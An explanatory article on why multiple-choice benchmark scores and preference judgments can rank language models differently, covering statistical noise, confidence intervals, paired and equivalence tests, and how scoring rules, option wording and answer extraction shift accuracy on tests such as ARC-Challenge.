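# Why multiple-choice scores and judgments of long answers can rank language models differently

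## What are the two kinds of test, and what is there to explain?

Researchers rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mainly by two kinds of test. A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions with listed options, and a model's score is the share of questions on which it chooses the answer marked correct. In a preference test, a person or another model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The two kinds of test can rank the same models differently. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred a process-supervised model's answers to a directly trained model's 58.2% of the time on 100 prompts. The process-supervised model showed no matching advantage on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge. They suggested that the preference test measured writing quality, while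 the benchmark measured comprehension and recall.

On the 1,172 school science questions of ARC-Challenge, the directly trained model, which had learned only from finished outputs, scored 84.0%. The process-supervised model, which had also learned from the steps in between, scored 80.5%, or about 41 fewer correct answers. The directly trained model had lost the preference test, so the two tests rank the models in opposite orders.

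Halawi and colleagues offered their explanation in one sentence, as a possibility, and did not test it. Part of it may well be right, but it fits their set-up imperfectly. They told GPT-4 to pick the better response "in terms of both accuracy and style", so a model could win by being correct, by writing well, or by some mixture of the two, and a single percentage cannot separate these.

The percentage is a win rate, the share of preference comparisons that a model wins. GPT-4 could also declare a tie, and the win rate is hard to interpret because the paper gives no rule for counting ties. The calculation probably left them out. With all 100 prompts included, the percentage would be a whole number, or could end in .5 if each tie counted as half a win, but the reported figure is 58.2%. Fifty-three wins in 91 decided comparisons, for example, would give that figure.

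### One question of each kind

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ARC, gives this as a typical Challenge question: "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are lustre, mass, weight and hardness, and the correct answer is lustre. Only the choice is scored, so a model that could write a good page on minerals gets the same single point as one that guessed correctly, and random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

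In another of their questions, a student's bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the keyed explanation is "less friction". A preference test could cover the same physics with an open prompt, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why a bicycle slows down sooner on gravel than on a smooth road." Here are two invented answers.

> **A.** Gravel causes more friction than a smooth road. Friction turns the bicycle's motion into heat, so the bicycle loses speed sooner.

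> **B.** Think of rolling a marble across a table and then across a thick carpet. The carpet drags on the marble, and gravel drags on your tyres in much the same way. We call that drag friction. It destroys the bicycle's energy bit by bit, which is why you have to keep pedalling!

Many readers would pick B because it suits a child and the marble helps. But B wrongly says that friction destroys energy. A physics teacher might pick A for that reason, while a parent might still pick B, and both choices could be reasonable. A model able to write A and a model able to write B would both very likely choose "less friction" on the ARC question, so the benchmark would not distinguish between them.

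A and B are free-form answers, meaning the model writes them without seeing any options. A judge model is a language model that picks or grades answers in place of a person, as GPT-4 did in the opening case. People judge answers on Arena, a website where users vote between answers from unnamed models. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. In the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1,503. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published these figures in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) and cautioned that the votes reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

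Multiple choice is at least as common in research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used multiple choice for at least some of their questions, 17.1% used a judge model at least in part, and 13.0% used human ratings.

### What the terms mean

Process supervision trains a model on the intermediate steps of a solution, either by having it imitate written steps or by rewarding correct ones. Outcome supervision trains it to imitate only the final answer, or rewards only that answer. For example, suppose there are three boxes of twelve eggs, five eggs break, and the model must work out how many are left. Process supervision would teach it the steps "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 5 = 31", while outcome supervision would teach it only "31". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes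 the field's attention as shifting from outcomes alone towards the process.

A model's reasoning trace is the series of steps it writes on the way to its final answer. A trace can be wrong even when the answer is right. For example, "3 × 12 = 35, and 35 − 4 = 31" gives the right number of eggs because its two errors cancel. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. Their metric, trace error, is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

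Recall means producing or recognising a fact learned in training, without a source text to consult. An ARC question about the name for a worldwide increase in temperature tests almost nothing but recall. Comprehension means drawing the right information or inference from a text or question in the prompt, such as finding how much notice a tenant must give in a lease that a user has pasted in. The lustre question requires both, because a model has to recall what lustre is and then infer that it is the only one of the four properties that can be identified by looking. Clark and colleagues classify the question as multihop reasoning, which joins several facts.

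A model that is better at recall may not be better at comprehension, although Halawi and colleagues mention the two together as if it would be. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models on factual questions without any source and, separately, on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. Without a source, Grok 4 scored 58.6% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. With a document, Claude led by 62.1% to 54.7%. The margins of error do not overlap in either case. The document test does not measure comprehension alone, since a model can understand a text and still add things that are not in it, but the reversal is large enough to suggest that comprehension and recall are at least two separate quantities.

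The word "comprehension" also has a narrower use in the literature. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses it for answering from learned associations, without working through steps. One example is a question about where Sammy might go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options. The paper reserves "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. By these definitions, much of what a multiple-choice benchmark rewards could be comprehension, even when its designers hoped for reasoning. That complaint differs from the one in the opening case, which uses "comprehension" in its ordinary sense.

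Style covers the features of an answer that can change while its claims stay the same, such as formatting, tone and wording. "Friction slows the bicycle" and "It's friction that slows your bike down!" make the same claim in different styles. Length is harder to classify because it can come from either style or content. Answer B above is longer than A partly because it is chatty, which is style, and partly because it mentions a marble, which is content.

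A construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure, such as science knowledge or helpfulness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Researchers have to infer a model's science knowledge from its scores, and validity is how far evidence supports that inference. If a model can spot the correct option from its wording without reading the question, a high score is poor evidence of science knowledge. Validity also depends on what a score is taken to show, so the same win rate can be good evidence of what users like and bad evidence of what a model knows. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

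Reliability is how closely a score would repeat with new questions, new samples of a model's answers or new judges. A preference result is unreliable if replacing the judge changes the winner. In *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark about inconsistencies in scientific papers, different judge models scored and ranked identical outputs differently. *PRISMM-Bench* uses multiple choice for that reason, since checking a letter against a key gives the same result every time. But reliability does not establish validity, since a bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms also gives the same result every time.

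### Five candidate explanations

In the opening case, the process-supervised model won the preference test but did worse on ARC-Challenge. There are at least five possible explanations for these two results, and they lead to different predictions.

Chance is the simplest explanation. The preference test used 100 prompts, with one answer from each model to each prompt, and another 100 prompts might have reversed the result. Researchers often don't check for this. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. If luck produced the win, the win rate should move towards 50% with more prompts.

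The cause may instead be how the multiple-choice test is scored. In separate scoring, the model rates each option without seeing the others. In options-shown scoring, the prompt includes all the options and the model picks a letter. The same model can do better under one procedure than the other, for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge of science. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, lists three such reasons: the order of the options, how software splits text into pieces for the model, and clues in the options themselves. ARC-Challenge still has no single agreed procedure. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) ran it in three configurations, with and without written reasoning. If this explanation is right, the 3.5-point gap between the two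 models should shrink or reverse when the scoring procedure changes.

Even a perfectly computed score might miss something, because picking an answer is a different task from writing one. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark that mixes text with other media, gave models the same 327 queries with options and then without. Accuracy was lower without options by roughly a factor of ten. For people, tested on 100 of the queries, it fell far less. The models' true drop may be smaller, because the study treats its scores without options as a lower bound, and it may differ for school science, which is very unlike multimedia puzzles. If the process-supervised model was better at writing answers but no better at picking them, its advantage should appear when someone removes the options and grades what it writes. One way to do that is answer matching, in which a model checks a free-form answer against a reference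 answer.

Judges' taste for style is the explanation closest to what Halawi and colleagues had in mind. A judge may reward clear layout, a warm tone or length, none of which can earn a point on ARC. *LaoBench* (2025), which tests models in the Lao language, ran both kinds of test and got slightly different rankings. It credits the difference to qualities such as explanation and coherence. That is plausible, but the judge's instructions also listed correctness and completeness, so those could have contributed too. The choice of judge also mattered, as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave Qwen models higher win rates than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A judge model's taste is hardest to trust in close contests, because its ratings agree less with people's when the answers are of similar quality (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). A win rate of 58.2% suggests a fairly close contest. If style explains the result,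 the advantage should largely vanish under style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates which model the judges would prefer if answers did not differ in length and formatting.

The remaining explanation is more favorable to process supervision: the model may have reasoned better in a way that a final choice does not reveal. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes that checking only final answers gives full credit to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. Models with similar final-answer scores can differ widely in their reasoning. Uesato and colleagues compared two models on school maths problems and found that one had a final-answer error of 16.6% and a trace error of 12.4%, while the other had 14.8% and 4.4%. A judge who reads a long answer may notice a bad step. If this explanation is right, the process-supervised model should have a lower trace error,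 and judges who check the steps should prefer it more strongly than judges who skim.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. GPT-4 may have preferred the process-supervised model's writing style, the model's answers may also have contained fewer mistakes, and the margin may partly reflect the particular hundred prompts. Some of the explanations also cover only one of the two results. A taste for style could explain the preference win but not the 3.5 points lost on ARC-Challenge. If the model reasoned better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, we would expect equal scores there, not lower ones. A quirk of multiple-choice scoring could explain the lower benchmark score but not the preference win. Unless chance produced both results, the opening case probably needs more than one explanation.

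## Could the disagreement be chance?

Two evenly matched models could easily produce a 58% win rate on 100 prompts. A benchmark score also shifts with the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to estimate this variation by treating the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar ones and calculating how far the average would move from one draw to the next.

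### How far a win rate can wander

Suppose a model wins 58 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of one comparison is p × (1 − p), where p is the true win rate. Averaging n independent comparisons divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed win rate and the true one. Using the observed rate of 0.58 for p, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

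An observed average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes 50%, the win rate of two equally preferred models. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split of 58 to 42 or wider about 13% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead, which works better for win rates near 0% or 100%. For 58 wins in 100, it gives nearly the same range, 48% to 67%.

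This doesn't mean that the win was luck. A true win rate of 58%, or even 65%, fits the result as well as 50% does or better, and 100 comparisons are simply too few to decide. Statisticians call an experiment's chance of detecting a real difference its power, and they usually aim for 80%. "Detecting" normally means that the 95% interval excludes 50%, which takes about 60 wins in 100. The number of decided comparisons needed for 80% power is approximately

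n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Decided comparisons needed for 80% power | Chance of 60 or more wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 18% |
| 58% | about 300 | 38% |
| 60% | about 190 | 54% |
| 70% | about 50 | 99% |

Halving a win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to distinguish it from chance. *SFT-TA* (2025) compared machine and human analyses of text on 100 pairs. It required 95% power, so it counted only win rates above 70% as reliable gains. A hundred comparisons can still be enough when the win rate is far from 50%. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), five of six win rates based on 100 comparisons had intervals entirely above 50%.

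### Two models, one set of questions

Suppose model A gets 990 questions right (84.5%) and model B gets 970 (82.8%) on a benchmark of 1,172 questions, the size of ARC-Challenge. The gap is 1.7 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the models had answered different sets of questions, the comparison would be unpaired, and the standard error of the gap would be √(1.06² + 1.10²), or about 1.5 points.

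But both models answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have helped both. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference on each question. If both models are right on 900 questions and both wrong on 112, the gap comes entirely from the other 160, of which A alone gets 90 right and B alone gets 70. The standard error is now √(90 + 70 − 20²/1,172) / 1,172, or about 1.1 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 3.8 points, so A's lead could be chance even with this more precise method.

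McNemar's test, one of the methods in the free software package *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), calculates how often a fair coin would split the same 160 questions 90 to 70 or more unevenly. This would happen about 13% of the time, which happens to match the figure for 58 wins in 100.

Pairing matters most on small benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analyzed HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison and by about 8 in a paired one. If the paired comparison also averages many answers to each problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

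Readers rarely have the question-by-question results, but they can estimate the paired error of a gap from the standard error of a single model's score. Wang found that the two were usually close across more than 100,000 pairs of models. By this estimate, the 3.5-point ARC-Challenge gap in the opening case is about three standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

The more comparisons someone makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a 14,042-question multiple-choice benchmark, and corrected for all 36 possible pairings. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were then no longer significant, although each of those three would have been if tested alone. Comparing the models question by question might have left fewer than three nonsignificant, but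 Chandrahas had only overall scores. Searching dozens of model pairs for disagreements between a benchmark and a preference test can likewise turn up some that are due to chance.

### "No significant difference" is not "equal"

In the worked example, A's lead over B was not significant, but this doesn't show that the two models perform equally well. The interval also includes a lead of 3.8 points, which is larger than the gap in the opening case. On a small enough benchmark, almost any two models will show no significant difference.

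To show that two models are equal for practical purposes, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the size below which a gap between the models would not matter. The models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the researcher runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, each ruling out a gap larger than the margin in one direction. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used this method with a margin of 5 points to check whether a change in models' settings affected their scores.

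With a margin of 2 points, the result establishes neither a difference between A and B nor their equivalence, because the 90% interval for their gap runs from about −0.1 to 3.5 points. If A alone had been right on 81 questions and B alone on 79, the interval would have been −1.6 to 1.9, and the models would have counted as equivalent. With a 5-point margin, they count as equivalent on the original result too. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the margin, and a claim that process supervision made "no difference" to a benchmark score means little unless the margin is stated.

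### What should count as a disagreement

A win rate and an accuracy gap are measured on different scales. A model whose answers are all slightly clearer could win every comparison before an attentive judge without scoring any higher on a benchmark. Even the same benchmark results can look like a large or small lead depending on how the lead is calculated. A leads B by 1.7 points of accuracy, but A also wins 90 of the 160 questions on which the models differ, a win rate of 56% with ties left out. So it makes no sense to conclude that the two tests disagree because a 58% win rate looks bigger than a 1.7-point gap.

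Two tests don't disagree just because only one gives a significant result. Suppose model A wins 62 of 100 preference comparisons with model B and leads by 1.7 points on the benchmark. Only the preference result is significant, but A is ahead on both tests, and its lead might well be significant on a benchmark with more questions.

The tests clearly disagree only when a different model leads on each and both leads are larger than chance would readily produce. Different winners alone are weak evidence, because two models that were equal on both tests would still split the wins about half the time. Requiring each result to be significant at the 5% level cuts that to about one case in 800, provided the two tests' errors are independent. The opening case meets this standard on ARC-Challenge but not in the preference test.

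### Noise from answers, judges and training

Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely ones. The same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. With one answer per prompt, the 4.9 points above already include this randomness, because each win depends on both which prompt came up and which answers the models happened to write.

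Researchers can reduce the noise from variation in a model's answers by collecting several answers to each question and averaging the scores. In Miller's idealised example, where questions are spread evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Adding more answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the noise from the choice of questions remains. Repeated runs on one set of questions therefore make scores look more precise than they are. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reran a model three times and found that its scores varied by less than half a point, but cautions against using that figure to judge whether two models differ.

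Miller advises against trying to remove the randomness in a model's answers by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most likely next word. A model that would otherwise answer a question correctly 60% of the time may then get it right every time, and one with a 40% chance may never get it right. These all-or-nothing results can increase the noise from the choice of questions. Zero temperature also doesn't remove all the randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 attempts at tasks by AI agents, found that scores still varied between identical runs.

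Inconsistency can also be worth measuring. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model got every variant right on repeated tries, those five averaged 85.8%. Chance alone explains part of the drop, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

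Those five models scored within about two points of each other on a single try, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models with similar average scores can therefore differ in ways a regular user would notice. The problem is probably smaller for school science questions, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from prompts that at least one model had already failed, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

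Judges also add noise. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reports that Messer and colleagues found almost no agreement among 28 graders of computing coursework who shared a marking guide, and that the graders were inconsistent even when they marked the same work again. Asking a judge for several verdicts on each pair of answers averages out some of this noise, but it doesn't add prompts. If a judge gives the same verdict ten times on each of 100 prompts, the standard error is still 4.9 points. Treating the verdicts as 1,000 separate comparisons would wrongly shrink it to 1.6.

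Judges can also fail to return a verdict. In *Towards Spec Learning*, the judge model gave no readable verdict on about 70% of the pairs in a psychotherapy dataset. At that rate, 100 planned comparisons yield about 30 readable verdicts, and the standard error rises to about 9 points.

Related questions cause the same kind of overcounting. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage. The exam by Kelly and colleagues also groups related prompts into families. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam's error bars come from resampling whole families rather than single prompts.

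None of these calculations covers chance differences between training runs. A training run starts from random numbers set by a "seed", so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models that differed only in the seed. Their ARC-Challenge scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so two such models would typically differ by about 1.1 points. That difference is small, but it comes from models that were trained from scratch and scored only about 40%.

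Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can be much less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Three runs are too few to show whether the low score was a rare failure or ordinary variation. If this spread is representative, two runs of one recipe would typically differ by about 6 points, enough to hide the ARC-Challenge gap in the opening case. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting even their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 training runs per recipe.

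Comparing two finished models can show only which of those two is better, and using more questions and prompts makes that answer more precise. To show that process supervision itself raises a win rate or lowers a benchmark score, researchers would have to train several models with it and several without.

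## How is a multiple-choice score computed, and what can move it besides knowledge?

More questions and more training runs reduce chance error, but they don't remove error from the scoring method. Language models output probabilities for the next piece of text, and researchers have to turn those probabilities into a choice among the listed options. Different ways of doing this can produce very different scores. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, measured the same model at 64% on ARC-Challenge with one method and 93% with another.

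### Where ARC-Challenge comes from

ARC stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge, and AI2 is the Allen Institute for AI. The benchmark is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle tests. Clark and colleagues collected 7,787 science questions from school tests for children aged about 8 to 13 and tried two simple programs on each one. One searched web text for a sentence that matched the question and an option. The other chose the option whose words appeared unusually often near the question's words. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set, and 1,172 of these form the test portion.

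"Which property of air does a barometer measure?" did not qualify for the Challenge Set, because "barometer" and "pressure" often occur together on the web. The lustre question did, because "mineral" occurs unusually often with wrong options such as "hardness". "Challenge" therefore meant hard for word-matching programs, not necessarily for children. Eighth-grade questions make up 41% of both the Challenge Set and the Easy Set. Clark and colleagues released 14 million science sentences along with the questions, and estimated from a sample that these mention relevant knowledge for 95% of the Challenge Set. Even so, none of the systems they tried in 2018 did significantly better than random guessing on that set.

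Whether ARC-Challenge has since become too easy depends on the scoring method. The 93% that Borchmann measured was for Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, and it leaves newer models little room to improve or to differ from one another. But researchers still use the method that gives lower scores, especially for models without chat training. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) used it in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* to test four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The scores ranged from 57% to 67%.

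### Scoring each option separately

Those lower figures come from separate scoring, in which the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:" but no list of options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core. A program calculates separately how likely the model is to continue the prompt with "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz". The most likely continuation counts as the model's choice.

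Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If an option consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, its probability is the product of each token's probability, given the question and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(option | question) = Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A log-probability is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more likely option. Each extra token usually adds another negative number, so long options tend to score lower than short ones even when they are right.

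Suppose the question is "What happens to a puddle on a hot, dry day?" and two of the options are "it freezes" (10 characters) and "the water evaporates" (20 characters). A hypothetical model gives the first a log-probability of −6.0 and the second −9.0. An evaluator can compare the two options in several ways.

| Scoring rule | "it freezes" | "the water evaporates" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −6.0 | −9.0 | it freezes |
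| Sum divided by number of characters | −0.60 | −0.45 | the water evaporates |
| Sum minus the option's sum without the question | −6.0 − (−7.0) = 1.0 | −9.0 − (−14.0) = 5.0 | the water evaporates |

By the first rule, "it freezes" is about 20 times as likely as the correct answer. Dividing by length reverses the choice, although the model and its probabilities are the same. The third rule measures how much the question raises an option's probability, so it corrects for phrases that are common whatever the question. It requires a second calculation with "Answer:" alone as the prompt, and the table uses assumed values of −7.0 and −14.0 for this.

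A single run can therefore produce more than one accuracy. The evaluation program in EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* reports accuracy under the first rule as "acc" and under a version of the second as "acc_norm". Dividing by the number of tokens is also possible, but the result then depends on how each model's software splits text into tokens.

Gu and colleagues compared these four rules on 15 models. On ARC-Challenge, the third rule gave the highest accuracy for two-thirds of the models, and dividing by characters gave the highest for the rest. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, dividing by characters was best for all 15. No rule was best on every benchmark, and a reader who sees only "ARC-Challenge: 55%" cannot tell which rule produced the score.

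### The wording of the options

Correcting for length doesn't help when a model assigns a high probability to the correct answer under a different name. In one question about ecological relationships, a small model trained by Janeiro and colleagues gave "mutualism" a log-probability of −3.6 and the correct option, "parasite-host", −4.2, so it got the question wrong. It gave the word "parasitism" −0.5.

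Janeiro and colleagues tested how much such wording matters by having a model translate English training text into Spanish and back. They trained one small model on the original text and another on the round-trip version. The two versions contained the same documents in different words, but the model trained on the original text scored 72.3% on the ARC Easy Set and the other scored 70.0%. On HellaSwag the gap was 4.4 points.

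Their remedy, ParaEval, has another model write up to five alternative wordings of every option, including the wrong ones. Each option then gets the score of its likeliest wording:

score(option) = max over wordings w of log P(w | question)

With this rule, the gap on the Easy Set fell to 0.1 points. On HellaSwag, the model with the round-trip training scored about a point higher. This is fairly good evidence that most of the original gap was due to wording, although it assumes that translation preserved the content. Judge models rated the Spanish text at 4.5 out of 5 for meaning, so the round trip probably lost a little meaning.

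Wording can change many individual answers without changing the average much. On the Easy Set, ParaEval turned 102 of the small English model's wrong answers right and 149 of its right answers wrong, for a net loss of about 2 points. Some of the original right answers had depended on clumsily worded wrong options. For example, a model had correctly chosen "They slow down" over "They speed up", but switched to the wrong answer when the options were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases".

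Adding alternative wordings for only the correct option raised an 8-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge score from 54.4% to 68.2%, but this is unfair because it gives the right answer more chances to be chosen. With alternatives for every option, the model scored 56.7%. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 0.3 points when every option had alternatives. Using up to five alternatives per option removed at most about a third of the gap between English and Spanish ARC-Challenge scores in the four large models. A larger pool of alternatives cut the gap for one of these models, Qwen2.5 72B, from 4.4 points to 1.9. The remaining gap may reflect real differences in ability, or wordings that nobody tried.

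### Showing the options and reading a letter

When the prompt shows the options, the simplest scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token. Each letter is normally a single token, so the scores don't need correcting for length, and the model no longer has to assign a high probability to an option's exact wording.

To answer by letter, a model has to connect letters with options, which weaker models may do badly. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports that one model scored 38% on the ARC Easy Set by letter and 70% when each option was scored separately. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both methods and keeping the better result, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) did. Two scores in the same column of a results table may then come from different methods. Spacing also matters. Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter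 in the list because many models treat a letter after a space and a letter at the start of a line as different tokens.

Showing the options usually raises the scores of stronger models, partly because some questions make little sense without them. Borchmann gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as an option. Puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they include a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions, and it classed 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set as hard to answer without the options.

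These questions probably don't explain the whole rise from 64% to 93%. If Llama 3.1 70B had guessed at random on all of them under separate scoring and got 93% of them right with the options shown, they would account for about 21 of the 29 points. Length and wording could explain some of the rest.

Developers often had not stated which method they used, so Borchmann reran their models with both and checked which result was closer to the published score. Several developers had apparently tested one model without showing it the answer options and the next model with them. Comparing published scores could therefore be misleading, as the results for three of the models show.

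| Model | Published score | Borchmann: separate scoring | Borchmann: options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4% | 47.3% | 86.6% |

In the published scores, Llama 3 beat Llama 2 by 35 points. When both were scored the same way, the lead was 7 points by separate scoring and 12 with the options shown. Qwen 14B's published lead over Llama 2 70B was 27 points, but it fell to 7 when both models saw the options, and by separate scoring Qwen was 10 points behind. The scoring method can therefore change which model ranks higher, even when the questions are identical.

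The choice of method has also affected conclusions about what models can do. Researchers had cited low scores on SIQA, a test of everyday social situations, as a sign that models lacked social common sense. In Borchmann's tests, showing the model the options raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 24 points, and the best models came within about 5 points of the human score.

Models that are shown the options can pick up clues from them alone, and many favour particular letters or positions. If a model chooses A whenever it is unsure, its score rises when more of the correct answers happen to be A. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found that reordering the options could change the ranking of models on a leaderboard. Researchers can reduce this effect by running each question with its options in several orders and averaging the results.

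### Letting the model write before it chooses

People who use chatbots never see these probabilities. In a third method, which is closer to ordinary use, the model writes a response to the question and its options, and a program or another model identifies the chosen option.

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared the choices that ten models wrote with two kinds of probability score. The tests were MMLU, the reading test Belebele, and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out false answers. One score used the option letters. The other used the full text of each option, but this was not separate scoring, because the prompt still listed all the options.

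On MMLU, Mistral-7B scored 38.5% by answer letter, 59.7% by full answer text and 52.8% in its written responses. Its most likely letter matched its written choice on only 43.5% of the questions. The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 41.3% by letter and 40.0% in writing, slightly ahead of Mistral-7B on the first measure but almost 13 points behind on the second.

Chat training made the two methods more consistent, at least for most models. The chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 56.6% by letter and 55.5% in writing. Its letter and written choices agreed on 84.5% of the questions, so they differed on about one in six despite the similar scores. All ten models are old, and several had no chat training, so these figures are better evidence about the methods than about how often current chatbots would contradict themselves.

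Written responses are harder to score because the evaluator has to identify the model's choice. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared letter probabilities with two ways of reading a response, using eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The first searched for 18 patterns, such as "correct answer is A", and counted the response as wrong if none matched. The second used xFinder, a pair of models trained to extract choices from text. Four people also read a sample of 1,000 responses to MMLU questions for comparison with the automatic methods.

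When the prompt required a fixed format, pattern matching agreed with the human readers at 97.9 on a scale that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 100. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, agreement fell to 84.3. The larger xFinder model's agreement with the human readers fell from 98.4 to 89.7. The human readers still agreed with one another at 97.0, so most of the responses with reasoning were clear enough to a person.

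This difference can change the apparent effect of reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.2 1B scored 51.2% with the fixed format and 47.0% with written reasoning when its answers were read by pattern matching, so reasoning seemed to hurt. When xFinder read the same responses, the scores were 52.3% and 54.8%, which suggests that reasoning helped. The reading method can also change a ranking. On OpenBookQA, another science test, when no format was required, Qwen2.5 7B ranked fourth of the eight models by pattern matching and first by xFinder.

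The xFinder results may be too high, however. In one response, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers judged that such contradictory responses gave no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 similar cases, and the larger xFinder model rejected only 1.9% of them.

The extractor also sometimes answered the question itself. The researchers gave it ARC questions with a text that listed the options and said that one was correct, without saying which. It returned a letter in 68% of cases, and 82% of those letters were right. A model could therefore get credit for a vague response because the extractor had supplied the correct answer. To deal with varied responses, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* used both a strict and a flexible extraction method when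 models reasoned in writing.

### Why training can move the score without changing knowledge

Further training can easily change a model's score under each method, even if the model forgets no science. Fine-tuning on text with a different vocabulary makes some wordings more likely and others less likely, which affects separate scoring. If the new text rarely contains a bare letter after "Answer:", the letter probabilities may become less informative. A model that learns to explain itself at length may state its choice where pattern matching misses it.

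In Lyu and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 70B on TruthfulQA, the measured effect of chat training depended on the scoring method. The chat version scored 1.4 points lower than the original in written responses, a difference small enough to be chance on 817 questions. It scored 16.4 points lower by letter and 4.4 points higher by full text. No single change in knowledge could explain all three figures, so at least part of the difference must come from how the model expresses its choices, though chat training may well have also changed what the model treats as true.

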